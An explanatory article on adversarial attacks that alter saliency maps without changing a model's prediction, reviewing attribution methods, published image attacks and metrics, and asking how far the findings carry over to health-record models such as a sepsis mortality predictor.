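# Adversarial attacks on saliency maps, and whether they carry over to health-record models

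## What is a saliency map, and what would it mean to attack one?

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction by a machine-learning model. For a photograph, it is usually a heat map over the picture, brightest where the pixels mattered most, and for a row of numbers, such as a patient's laboratory results, it is a ranked list or a bar chart. Researchers developed these displays because the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, make so many intermediate calculations that nobody can trace a prediction by reading the model. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, count this opacity among the main obstacles to using such models in hospitals.

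Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that a barely visible alteration to a photograph can substantially change its saliency map while the model's label stays the same. Hospitals keep much of their patient information in electronic health records (EHRs), which store diagnoses, drugs, measurements and notes ordered by time. The results on photographs don't establish whether explanations of models trained on these records are as easy to disturb.

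Suppose a 68-year-old woman is on her second day in intensive care with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A model uses her record to estimate a 71% chance that she will die in hospital. The screen lists five features beside this estimate, each with a number for its share in the prediction: lactate (an acid that builds up when tissue lacks oxygen), the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), age, creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and heart rate.

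The patient is invented, but the list is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of sepsis models, found that age, lactate, vasopressor exposure and kidney measures were among the predictors that explanations highlighted most often. However, most of the reviewed studies that explained their models ranked features for a whole group of patients, so lists for a single patient are less common in this literature than explanations overall.

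The model is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …), one for each feature, and returns a score for each class, here "dies" and "survives". The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Attribution methods often explain the predicted class's score before softmax is applied. We write this score as S(x).

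A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. A saliency map is the set of these numbers for one input, drawn as an image or laid out as a table. In many maps the numbers can be positive or negative, and these maps conventionally show features that raise the score in red and features that lower it in blue.

### How attribution methods arrive at their numbers

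The simple gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to each feature, usually without its sign:

aᵢ = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

The simple gradient measures how fast the score would change if only feature i changed slightly. A large value for lactate means that the score is sensitive to small changes in lactate near this patient's values, not that lactate raised her score to its current level. Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ, comes closer to measuring how much a feature contributed to the score, because it multiplies the slope by the feature's value and keeps the sign. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, averages the simple gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.

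Slopes can mislead when a score levels off, a problem called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example S(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). This function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the simple gradient and gradient times input both make the feature look nearly irrelevant. The score might well have leveled off in this way for a patient whose lactate is already very high.

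Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), get round the plateau. The user first picks a baseline x′, the reference input against which the method measures each feature's contribution. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

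aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, this returns the full 0.993. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on the baseline. Take a score that is the product of two features, S = x₁x₂, at the point where both equal 1. Sarpong and Commey calculate that against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives half the credit. Against (1, 0), the second feature receives all of it. Both answers are correct because they describe different comparisons. For images, the usual suggested baseline is a black picture. A clinical table has no such obvious blank, because a heart rate of zero describes a dead patient rather than a missing measurement. Analysts often use average values or a sample of other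 patients instead.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT work backwards through the network. LRP divides the output score among the units layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit fed forward, until the whole score has reached the input features. DeepLIFT instead divides the difference between the output score and the baseline's score, in proportion to how far each unit's activity differs from its activity under the baseline.

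These methods are closely related. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that the standard versions of both are equivalent to computing a gradient with a modified slope at each nonlinear unit. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, the usual form of LRP is gradient times input. Agreement between two such maps is therefore weak evidence that either is correct. All the methods so far are gradient-based attribution methods, because they compute attributions from the derivative of the model's score or a close variant of it.

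Removal-based attribution needs no derivative. It replaces features with reference values and records what happens to the output. The simplest version, occlusion, replaces one feature at a time. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, does this for combinations of features, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

aᵢ = average, over all orderings of the features, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

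In this formula, S (without brackets) is the set of features that come before i in the ordering, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Lactate's SHAP value is the average change in the output when lactate is added to the features already known. There are 32 subsets to evaluate with five features and over a billion with thirty. KernelSHAP therefore evaluates a sample of subsets and fits a weighted regression to the results, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the exact values quickly.

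In SHAP, "only those features are known" can also mean two different things. The interventional version fills in the missing features from reference patients, whatever the known values are. The conditional version averages over patients who resemble this one in the known features. The two versions agree only when the features are independent, and lactate and vasopressor dose are not independent in a sick patient.

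LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates random variations of the input and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the variations nearest the original input. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Like KernelSHAP, LIME uses only the model's outputs.

Attention weights come from inside the model. Some networks that read sequences, such as a patient's successive visits, use them to summarize the sequence as a weighted sum of its elements, and many papers present the weights as a measure of importance. Jin and colleagues caution that the network often computes these weights over representations that already mix several inputs, so a high weight on one visit need not mean that visit itself drove the prediction. There is also evidence that quite different weights can yield nearly the same output.

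These numbers describe the model and do not estimate the effect of a treatment. A high attribution for lactate does not mean that lowering the patient's lactate would lower her risk by the same amount.

### Which methods go with which data

Gradient-based methods were developed largely for images and still dominate there. Medical imaging studies often use Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of an image network to draw a coarse heat map of the regions that counted in favour of a class. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME were the most common explanation methods, though only 40 of its 213 studies used any.

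Models built on clinical tables are mostly explained with SHAP. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, surveyed 71 papers on health tables and time series, over 90% of them from the last two years of the period covered. A later scoping review, *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, reports that SHAP was the most frequent method in that survey. One reason is that many clinical models are ensembles of decision trees, for which TreeSHAP is fast enough to run at the bedside, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*.

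For records kept as sequences, Jin and colleagues describe attention models as routine for predicting heart failure, sepsis and death in intensive care. Di Martino and Delmastro report that image-style networks applied to time series mostly use gradient-based methods from computer vision. Results about gradients on photographs are therefore directly relevant to some health-record models, but only indirectly relevant to the many that pair decision trees with SHAP.

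### Attacking the prediction, attacking the explanation

A prediction attack is a small change to the input that alters the predicted class. This is the usual "adversarial example", which researchers have studied since the early 2000s. In the sepsis case, someone would adjust a few values in the record until the model's prediction switched from "dies" to "survives".

An explanation attack is a small change to the input that alters the explanation but keeps the predicted class. The model still predicts death, but lactate has dropped down the list and heart rate has climbed. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that such attacks may be especially hard to detect, because the label gives no sign that anything has happened. They state the attacker's problem as an optimisation. In the notation used here, with a(x) for the attributions of input x and δ for the change:

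maximise D(a(x), a(x + δ)) over all δ

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and class(x + δ) = class(x)

D measures the difference between two explanations in whatever way the attacker cares about, for instance by counting how many of the top features drop out of the top group. The first constraint, the perturbation budget, limits how far the attacker may change the input. The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. The second constraint requires the predicted class to stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues also rescale each set of attributions to add up to 1, so that an attack has to change the relative importance of features and gains nothing by shrinking all the attributions together.

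Requiring the predicted class to stay the same still allows the predicted risk to change. If the model predicts death whenever the probability exceeds 50%, our patient's risk could fall from 71% to 52% without changing the class. That hardly matters for a photograph labelled "dog", but a doctor who reads the percentage would see the drop. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses a stricter condition, that the model's output must stay approximately the same. This condition seems more suitable for a model that reports a risk.

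### Measuring the change in the input and in the explanation

The table shows an invented attack on the sepsis record. The input changes are in standard deviations because a one-unit change in lactate isn't comparable to a one-unit change in heart rate.

| Feature | Change to input | Share of attribution before (rank) | Share after (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.10 | 0.40 (1) | 0.10 (4) |
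| Vasopressor dose | 0 | 0.25 (2) | 0.20 (3) |
| Age | 0 | 0.20 (3) | 0.35 (1) |
| Creatinine | −0.10 | 0.10 (4) | 0.05 (5) |
| Heart rate | +0.05 | 0.05 (5) | 0.30 (2) |

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature, 0.10. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.25. The literature also uses the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (0.15 here), and the L0 norm, which is the number of features changed (3).

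The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker may make. If he changed only heart rate, by 0.25, the L1 norm would be the same as before, but the L-infinity norm would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, exceeding a budget of 0.10. Ghorbani and colleagues chose L-infinity because it tightly limits how much each feature can change. It doesn't limit how many features change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an L-infinity budget of one unit lets all of them change at once.

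Two measures of similarity between explanations recur in this literature. Spearman rank correlation compares the explanations' full rankings of the features. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With n features, rank differences dᵢ and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)). In the table, the ranks shift by 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, so the squares add up to 24 and the correlation is 1 − 144/120 = −0.2.

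Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that remain in the top k after the change. Here the top two features were lactate and vasopressor dose and are now age and heart rate, so the top-2 overlap is zero. The top-3 overlap is two thirds, since vasopressor dose and age are in both lists. A paper could describe the same attack as total or moderate depending on its k, so it helps to check k before comparing results. Top-k overlap suits a reader who looks only at the top of the list, whereas Spearman correlation gives a reshuffle among hundreds of trivial features as much weight as one at the top.

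Attribution robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One measure is max-sensitivity, the greatest distance between the attributions for the original input and those for any input within a given radius of it. Because this measures the worst case, it can be high even when random noise of the same size barely changes the explanation.

### What the attacker can see

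An attacker with full access has the model itself, including its weights. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can differentiate the explanation with respect to the input to find which direction to move each value to change the attributions most. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, checks that the total change is within the budget and that the predicted class is the same, and repeats. Each gradient calculation covers all the features at once, however many there are.

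An attacker who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to estimate those directions by trial. Nudging each feature in turn and noting the effect on the score takes one query per feature plus one for the starting point, and this yields only a rough simple gradient. To learn how that gradient would change, the attacker must repeat the process around each nudged input. Done naively, this takes 36 queries for the five sepsis features and more than 22 billion for the colour image. More efficient searches need far fewer, and Baniecki and Biecek cite explanation attacks that work without access to the model. Still, hiding the model's internals probably protects a short clinical table much less than it protects an image.

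The gap narrows further if the system displays its explanation with each prediction, because the attacker can then read the explanation he wants to change and needs six queries instead of 36. It also narrows for SHAP and LIME, which can run on outputs alone, so he can compute those explanations himself if he can guess the settings and the reference data.

Full access to the model helps an attacker less when the model is a decision tree. A tree's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero at nearly every point and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input. The attacker can still read the positions of the jumps from the model, which helps, but has to search for a good change instead of calculating one. In every case discussed here, the attacker changes only the patient's input. Altering the model or its reference data can also falsify an explanation,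 but it requires a different kind of access.

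## How can a small change to an image alter its saliency map but not its label?

An attacker with full access to a network can calculate which small changes to an image would distort its saliency map most. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this and tested it on photographs.

### The attack, step by step

The attacker first chooses D, a measure of how much the map has changed. D has to be differentiable because the attack follows its slope. The number of pixels that have left the top group can't be used because it changes in whole-number jumps. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore use three smooth functions, in which x₀ is the original image and aᵢ(x) is pixel i's share of the total attribution in the altered image x.

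- Top-k attack: D(x) = −Σ aᵢ(x), summed over the k pixels that had the largest attributions in x₀.
- Mass-center attack: D(x) = ‖C(x) − C(x₀)‖₂, where C is the average position of all the pixels, weighted by their shares.
- Targeted attack: D(x) = Σ aᵢ(x), summed over a region that the attacker picks.

The top-k attack reduces the attribution of the pixels that originally mattered most, regardless of where that attribution goes. The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass as far across the image as it can, on the reasoning that this point often attracts the viewer's attention. The targeted attack concentrates attribution in a chosen region.

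Each step then changes the image as follows:

xₚ = xₚ₋₁ + α · sign(∇D(xₚ₋₁))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, α. This suits an L-infinity constraint, which limits each pixel's change separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another. If a value ends up more than ε from where it started, the algorithm clips it back to the limit.

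After the last step, the algorithm discards every version of the image it has produced that has a different predicted class, and returns the remaining one with the largest D. It uses the label only in this final selection.

To illustrate the loop with two features, take S = x₁x₂ again, with x₁ = 1.00 and x₂ = 1.10, and suppose that the class is "positive" whenever S is above 1. The simple gradient is x₂ = 1.10 for the first feature and x₁ = 1.00 for the second, so the first feature ranks higher. To reduce the first feature's share, x₂/(x₁ + x₂), the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂ in steps of 0.05. The first step gives (1.05, 1.05), a tie, and the second gives (1.10, 1.00), which ranks the second feature higher. If the budget is 0.10, a third step would exceed it, and clipping would return the input to (1.10, 1.00). The score is 1.10 both before and after the attack, so the label stays positive.

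This example only reverses a near tie, with the first feature's share falling from 52% to 48%, but an attack on a photograph can change far more pixel values.

### Why the attacker swaps ReLU for softplus

The two-feature score is convenient because its slope changes smoothly, which isn't true of most image networks. A ReLU consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a network of ReLUs computes a score made of many linear pieces. The simple gradient is constant within each piece, so its derivative there is zero, and so is ∇D. The map does change when the image crosses from one piece to the next, but an attacker can't use ∇D to find the direction of the border.

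Ghorbani and colleagues get round this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, while they calculate the direction of each step. With a parameter β that sets how tightly the curve bends, softplus is

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

For large β the curve is almost indistinguishable from a ReLU, but nearly all of its bend lies very close to zero. At z = 0.1, the second derivative is about 2.0 when β is 10 but only about 0.005 when β is 100. A small β therefore gives the attacker a usable slope in more places, but the resulting network differs slightly from the original.

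Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the same substitution and raised β from 10 to 100 during the attack, making the approximation steadily more exact. They found that this improved the results slightly but wasn't essential. In both papers, the researchers used the substitution only to find the altered image. The attack still worked when they ran that image through the original ReLU network.

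### What happened on ImageNet

For their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues drew 512 correctly classified photographs at random from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They used SqueezeNet, a compact image network from 2016, and explained its predictions with the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Each attack ran for 300 steps of 0.5 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. A limit of 8 on that scale lets each pixel value change by about 3% of its range. A value that changed in the same direction at every step would reach this limit after 16 steps, so the algorithm spent most of the run searching among images already close to the limit.

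The predicted labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. The top-k and mass-center attacks both reduced top-1000 overlap and Spearman correlation far more than random noise did. The two attacks scored about the same on both measures, but the mass-center attack changed the maps more visibly. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

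There are no averages for the targeted attack because the attacker has to choose a region for each picture. In one example, the network correctly labeled a photograph as a trailer truck, and the attack, with a budget of 8, moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it.

As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel up or down by the full budget. At a budget of 8, the average top-1000 overlap fell below 30% for all three methods. An ImageNet picture of the size these networks take has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated sets of 1,000 would share about 2%. An overlap of nearly 30% is well above that, but it still seems alarmingly low for random noise.

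In their appendix, however, random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small local patches of importance were sensitive to it. Of the measures they tried, how far the map's center moved agreed best with the visible change. Top-1000 overlap can evidently fall sharply even when the map looks much the same to a viewer.

They repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and found the maps less fragile than on ImageNet. They attribute this to the smaller number of inputs. But the comparison is loose because the network and k also differed. They trained their own network, which had 73% accuracy, and counted the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, of which unrelated maps would share about 10% by chance.

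### Does top-k overlap exaggerate the damage?

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that top-k overlap can overstate how much a saliency map has changed. If every important pixel moves one place to the left, the overlap may drop to almost nothing, even though the map still highlights the same petal or wheel. They propose measures that tolerate such shifts. The basic version counts a top pixel in one map as matched if any top pixel in the other map lies within w pixels of it, horizontally and vertically. With w = 0 this is ordinary top-k overlap, and with w = 3 the match can be anywhere in a 7-by-7 window around the pixel.

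They added random noise to about 500 ImageNet pictures and computed saliency maps for the predictions of ResNet50, a widely used image network with 50 layers. The table gives the average similarity between the maps before and after the noise was added.

| Attribution method | Top-k overlap | Match within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
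| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Going by the figures for the first three methods, noise seems mostly to move importance between neighbouring pixels, which fits the observation about overall shape in the appendix to Ghorbani and colleagues' paper. LRP is an exception, since only a quarter of its top pixels had a match nearby.

But the new measure is much easier to score well on. If 1,000 pixels lay at random positions in a 227-by-227 image, the 7-by-7 windows around them would cover about 60% of it, so two unrelated maps of this kind would score about 0.6. Important pixels in real maps are clustered, so the score for unrelated real maps will differ, but part of the rise from 0.26 to 0.71 for integrated gradients comes from the more lenient measure.

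The same caution applies to deliberate attacks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. After the top-k attack, the ordinary overlap was about 40%, and allowing a shift of one pixel raised the match above 90%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attack makes only local changes on such images. But they counted the top 100 of only 784 pixels, and one-pixel windows around 100 random positions would cover about two thirds of the image.

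They also propose a way to keep the top pixels from all coming from one small spot. An algorithm takes the most important pixel, rules out its neighbours, takes the most important one left, and continues until it has k pixels. This raised the three-pixel match for integrated gradients under random noise to 0.84. But spreading the pixels out makes their windows cover more of the picture, which again makes chance matches more likely.

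To test which measure agrees with human judgement, Kamath and colleagues showed people flower photographs, each with one map from the original image and one from an altered version. They report that 70.37% of the results agreed with the tolerant measure and 29.63% with top-k overlap. These figures overstate the support for the tolerant measure, because a response counted for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map. If someone said that both maps related to the image but looked different, the response counted for the tolerant measure, even though that person had noticed a change.

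Their argument is most convincing about noise. On MNIST, adding one fixed random pattern to every image reduced the top-k overlap for integrated gradients to 0.59 on average, so a pattern chosen without using the image or the network could pass for a fairly good attack. On flower photographs, however, random noise left an average overlap of 0.82, whereas three sample images attacked with the top-k method had overlaps between 0.04 and 0.45. In another attacked flower image, the overlap was 0.14, and counting pixels up to two pixels apart as matches raised it only to 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map's pixels one starts from. Some of the importance in that image had shifted to nearby pixels, but much of it had moved further.

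Kamath and colleagues also modified the attack to maximise the change in their own measure. To their surprise, the new attack was weaker than the original. This could mean that large shifts in importance are hard to produce, or only that this search method is poor at finding them. It is clearer that an overlap below 30% on ImageNet does not show that random noise changes saliency maps in a way a viewer would notice.

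Tolerance for small shifts between neighbouring pixels has no direct equivalent in a table of laboratory results. If heart rate replaces lactate at the top of the sepsis patient's list, the change can't be treated as a small shift in position. The closest parallel would be a swap between two measurements that carry much the same information, such as creatinine and urea, which both reflect kidney function.

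### Attacking explanations that name training examples

Influence functions explain a prediction by pointing to training examples instead of pixels. They estimate how much the model's error on the current image would change if a particular training image had counted for more during training. For a training image zᵢ and a test image z, the influence is

I(zᵢ, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here L is the loss, which measures the model's error on one image. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Only ∇L(z) depends on the test image, so Ghorbani and colleagues could treat the influence as approximately linear in the pixels and change the image in one step. They moved every pixel by ε in the direction that reduced the combined influence of the three most influential training images.

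They tested this on an Inception v3 network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. The network was already trained on ImageNet, and they retrained only its last layer on 1,000 flower photographs. It classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. Across 200 test images, a change of size 8 left an average of only 2 of the 5 most influential training images in the top five. The training images' influences before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. With random noise of a slightly larger size, about 10, the rank correlation was still 0.8.

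In one case, the three training images with the most influence on the classification of a sunflower were originally similar sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack they were pink and red roses, although the network was even more confident that the picture showed a sunflower. The effects of the attack and the noise differ much more here than they did in top-1000 overlap on ImageNet, and allowing for small shifts between neighbouring pixels could not explain the difference. However, this was a single task with two classes, and influence was calculated only for the parameters of the last layer.

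### Choosing the whole map

Dombrowski and colleagues set the attacker a harder task: choose any complete saliency map, then find a small change to the image that makes the network produce it. In their opening example, the altered image's map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

The method minimises the following loss, in which h(x) is the saliency map, hᵗ is the map that the attacker wants, and g(x) is the network's output for all the classes:

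loss = ‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

The first term makes the map resemble the target. The second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. After each step, the algorithm resets any pixel value that has left the valid range. The output influences every step, unlike in the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. Keeping the output close to its original value is also the stricter condition that Baniecki and Biecek use.

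The experiments tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network from 2014: the simple gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation (which discards negative values as it works back through the network) and pattern attribution (which weights the backward pass with patterns learned from data). Each method had 100 runs. Each run took two random ImageNet photographs, computed the saliency map of one, and altered the other until its map looked the same, so that, for example, a picture of a dog had the map of a cat picture.

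All the labels stayed the same, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. If an attack on the sepsis model changed its output as little, the screen would still show a risk of 71%.

The loss contains no fixed limit on the change to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead compared the original and altered images afterwards, by eye and with three measures of similarity, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. By every measure, the altered images were very close to the originals and their maps were close to the targets. Without a common limit on the change, one can't rank this attack by strength against those of Ghorbani and colleagues.

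The attack also gave comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and it worked for LRP on CIFAR-10. It is better evidence of real fragility than any loss of top-k overlap, because random noise may scatter a map's top pixels but will not make a dog's map look like a particular cat's.

### Medical images and newer networks

Targeted perturbations work on chest X-rays as well as on photographs of dogs. On CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, specially designed changes to the image moved saliency maps towards a chosen explanation while preserving the model's predictions.

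Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran a broader test, with methods published as late as 2025, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They used skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays, all at 224 by 224 pixels. Four of their eight models were convolutional networks, the same type as SqueezeNet and VGG-16. The other four were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to combine them. They applied eight explanation methods to the convolutional networks and two to the transformers.

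Their attack derives from the top-k attack. It reduces the average attribution of the pixels that were initially most important, adds a small penalty for moving away from the original label, and keeps the best image that still has that label. It ran for 100 steps on 100 images per method, with a budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 8 in the ImageNet results above.

Even so, many maps changed considerably. For the chest X-rays explained on ResNet50, the average SSIM between the maps before and after the attack was 0.31 for the simple gradient, 0.32 for integrated gradients and 0.41 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's maps changed least, at 0.64. Integrated gradients did barely better than the simple gradient on these X-rays, but much better on retinal scans with the same network (0.68 against 0.30). The ranking that Ghorbani and colleagues found on photographs therefore doesn't hold for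 every kind of medical image.

Repetto and colleagues also measured how ordinary damage to an image changes its saliency map. One type of damage was reduced contrast, which a difference in lighting or scanner settings might cause. The table shows the SSIM between maps for the skin photographs, where a lower value means a larger change.

| Explanation method and model | After the attack | After reduced contrast |
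|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, ResNet50 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet50 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| DeepLIFT, ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| LibraGrad, ViT | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP, ViT | 0.95 | 0.87 |

ViT is the standard vision transformer. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and LibraGrad adjusts how gradients pass back through them. The columns don't fairly compare deliberate and accidental changes, because the contrast change did not have to fit the attack's budget and covered the whole test set, including any images whose label changed. ResNet50 was still almost as accurate after the contrast change (0.90) as on the clean images used for the attack (0.91).

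A routine loss of contrast changed the simple gradient's map almost as much as a deliberate attack did. Grad-CAM's coarse maps barely changed when the image lost contrast but changed a great deal under attack, so a hospital that tested Grad-CAM only on everyday image faults would conclude that it was stable. The attack changed SmoothGrad's maps no more than the loss of contrast did, and part of the change in those maps may come from the random noise that SmoothGrad adds.

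AttnLRP resisted the attack best. On the retinal scans explained with ViT, its SSIM rounded to 1.00, so the attack had almost no effect. Its score was lower with some other transformers, falling to 0.53 for chest X-rays with MedViT, a transformer designed for medical images. A high score shows only that this particular attack failed. An explanation can look robust because its gradients are hard for the attacker to follow, and a different search might then succeed.

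The choice of measure also affects these results. Repetto and colleagues introduced a measure that averages each map over small neighbourhoods, then compares how the two maps distribute importance. For the chest X-rays on ResNet50, the simple gradient and SmoothGrad scored almost the same for stability on this measure, at 0.76 and 0.75, although SmoothGrad scored twice as high as the simple gradient on SSIM. The simple gradient seems to lose its fine detail but keep importance in roughly the same regions, much as Kamath and colleagues would expect. Repetto and colleagues suggest that measures that compare values one by one may be more appropriate for data without a spatial layout, such as tables.

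### An attack without the model's weights

All the attacks so far assume that the attacker can calculate gradients inside the network. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't use these gradients. The attacker submits images and sees only the predictions and explanations that come back. The attacker also makes a single change to the image instead of hundreds.

The method borrows material from another picture. Suppose the network classifies a photograph as a dog and considers "cat" the next most likely class. The attacker looks through a collection of cat pictures for the one that the network labels most confidently, and asks for its explanation. This shows him which pixel values counted most in favour of "cat". He then blends those values, and no others, into the dog picture:

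new value = (1 − α) × dog value + α × cat value

With α = 0.03, each selected value moves 3% of the way towards the cat picture. This is meant to add features that the explanation method marks as important while keeping the label the same. On CIFAR-10, pictures from the runner-up class worked at least as well as pictures from any other class.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. To measure how much an explanation changed, they summed the absolute differences in attribution and expressed the sum as a percentage of the original total. They compared this change with the change caused by random Gaussian noise. The table gives results with α = 0.03 for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. The last column is the average change in the network's confidence in its original class, in percentage points.

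| Network | Share of favourable features blended in | Explanation change, attack | Explanation change, noise | Confidence change, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 |

The attack on the transformer is convincing, since it changed the explanation more than twice as much as noise did and moved the confidence by only about one point. On ResNet-18, noise changed the explanation more than the attack did at the smallest setting and almost as much at the next. The attack had the larger effect when it blended in many more features. With α = 0.15 and 80% of the favourable features, it changed the explanation by 110.6%, compared with 96.4% for noise, but it also moved the confidence by almost 17 points. The attacked images differed slightly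 more from the originals than the noisy ones did, so some of the advantage over noise comes from a larger change to the image.

The percentages for eXIAA may include changes that a viewer wouldn't see. If every attribution in a map doubled, that would count as a change of 100%, although every pixel would keep its rank and the heat map would look the same after rescaling. Ghorbani and colleagues ruled this out by making the attributions add up to 1. The eXIAA percentages therefore can't be compared with top-k overlap.

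The attack matters for clinical systems mainly because it requires only a program that displays its explanations and a collection of other images, which the attacker can supply. Pesce and colleagues suggest that the method could also work on time series, text and tables, but they tested it only on images. Blending 3% of one photograph into another produces a valid photograph, but doing the same with two patients' records would produce three hundredths of a diagnosis code, which no real record contains.

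## Why do explanations move so far when the prediction does not?

A function of two features is enough to show the effect. Let the output be whichever feature is larger:

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂)

The form on the right is a tiny neural network with one ReLU. At (0.51, 0.49) the output is 0.51 and only x₁ affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.49, 0.51) the output is still 0.51, but only x₂ affects it, so the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.02 moved all the importance from x₁ to x₂. Gradient times input changes from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51), and so do integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0).

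The graph of this function is two planes with different slopes that meet in a crease along the line x₁ = x₂. The prediction depends on the graph's height and the explanation depends on its slope, so a small step across the crease can change the explanation completely while hardly changing the prediction. A network with many ReLUs has many creases, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that inputs near them are especially fragile.

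The averaging in integrated gradients doesn't soften the flip here, because the crease runs through the baseline and each path stays on one side of it. With a baseline of (0, 0.3), the path to (0.51, 0.49) crosses the crease near its end, and the attributions are (0.03, 0.18). For (0.49, 0.51) they are (0, 0.21), a much smaller change. When a path crosses a crease partway, moving the input only shifts the crossing point a little. This may partly explain why integrated gradients were the hardest method to attack on ImageNet.

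The flip also depends on how sharp the crease is. If softplus with sharpness β replaces the ReLU, the gradient becomes (s, 1 − s), where

s = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂)))

At (0.51, 0.49), the gradient is about (0.88, 0.12) for β = 100 and (0.505, 0.495) for β = 1. Moving to (0.49, 0.51) swaps the two components in each case, so each feature's gradient changes by 0.76 when the crease is sharp (β = 100) and by 0.01 when it is gentle (β = 1).

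### The Hessian measures how fast the gradient changes

The same reasoning applies to any smooth score S(x). The slope with respect to feature i is itself a function of all the features, so a small change δ alters it by about Σⱼ (∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)δⱼ. For all the features together,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

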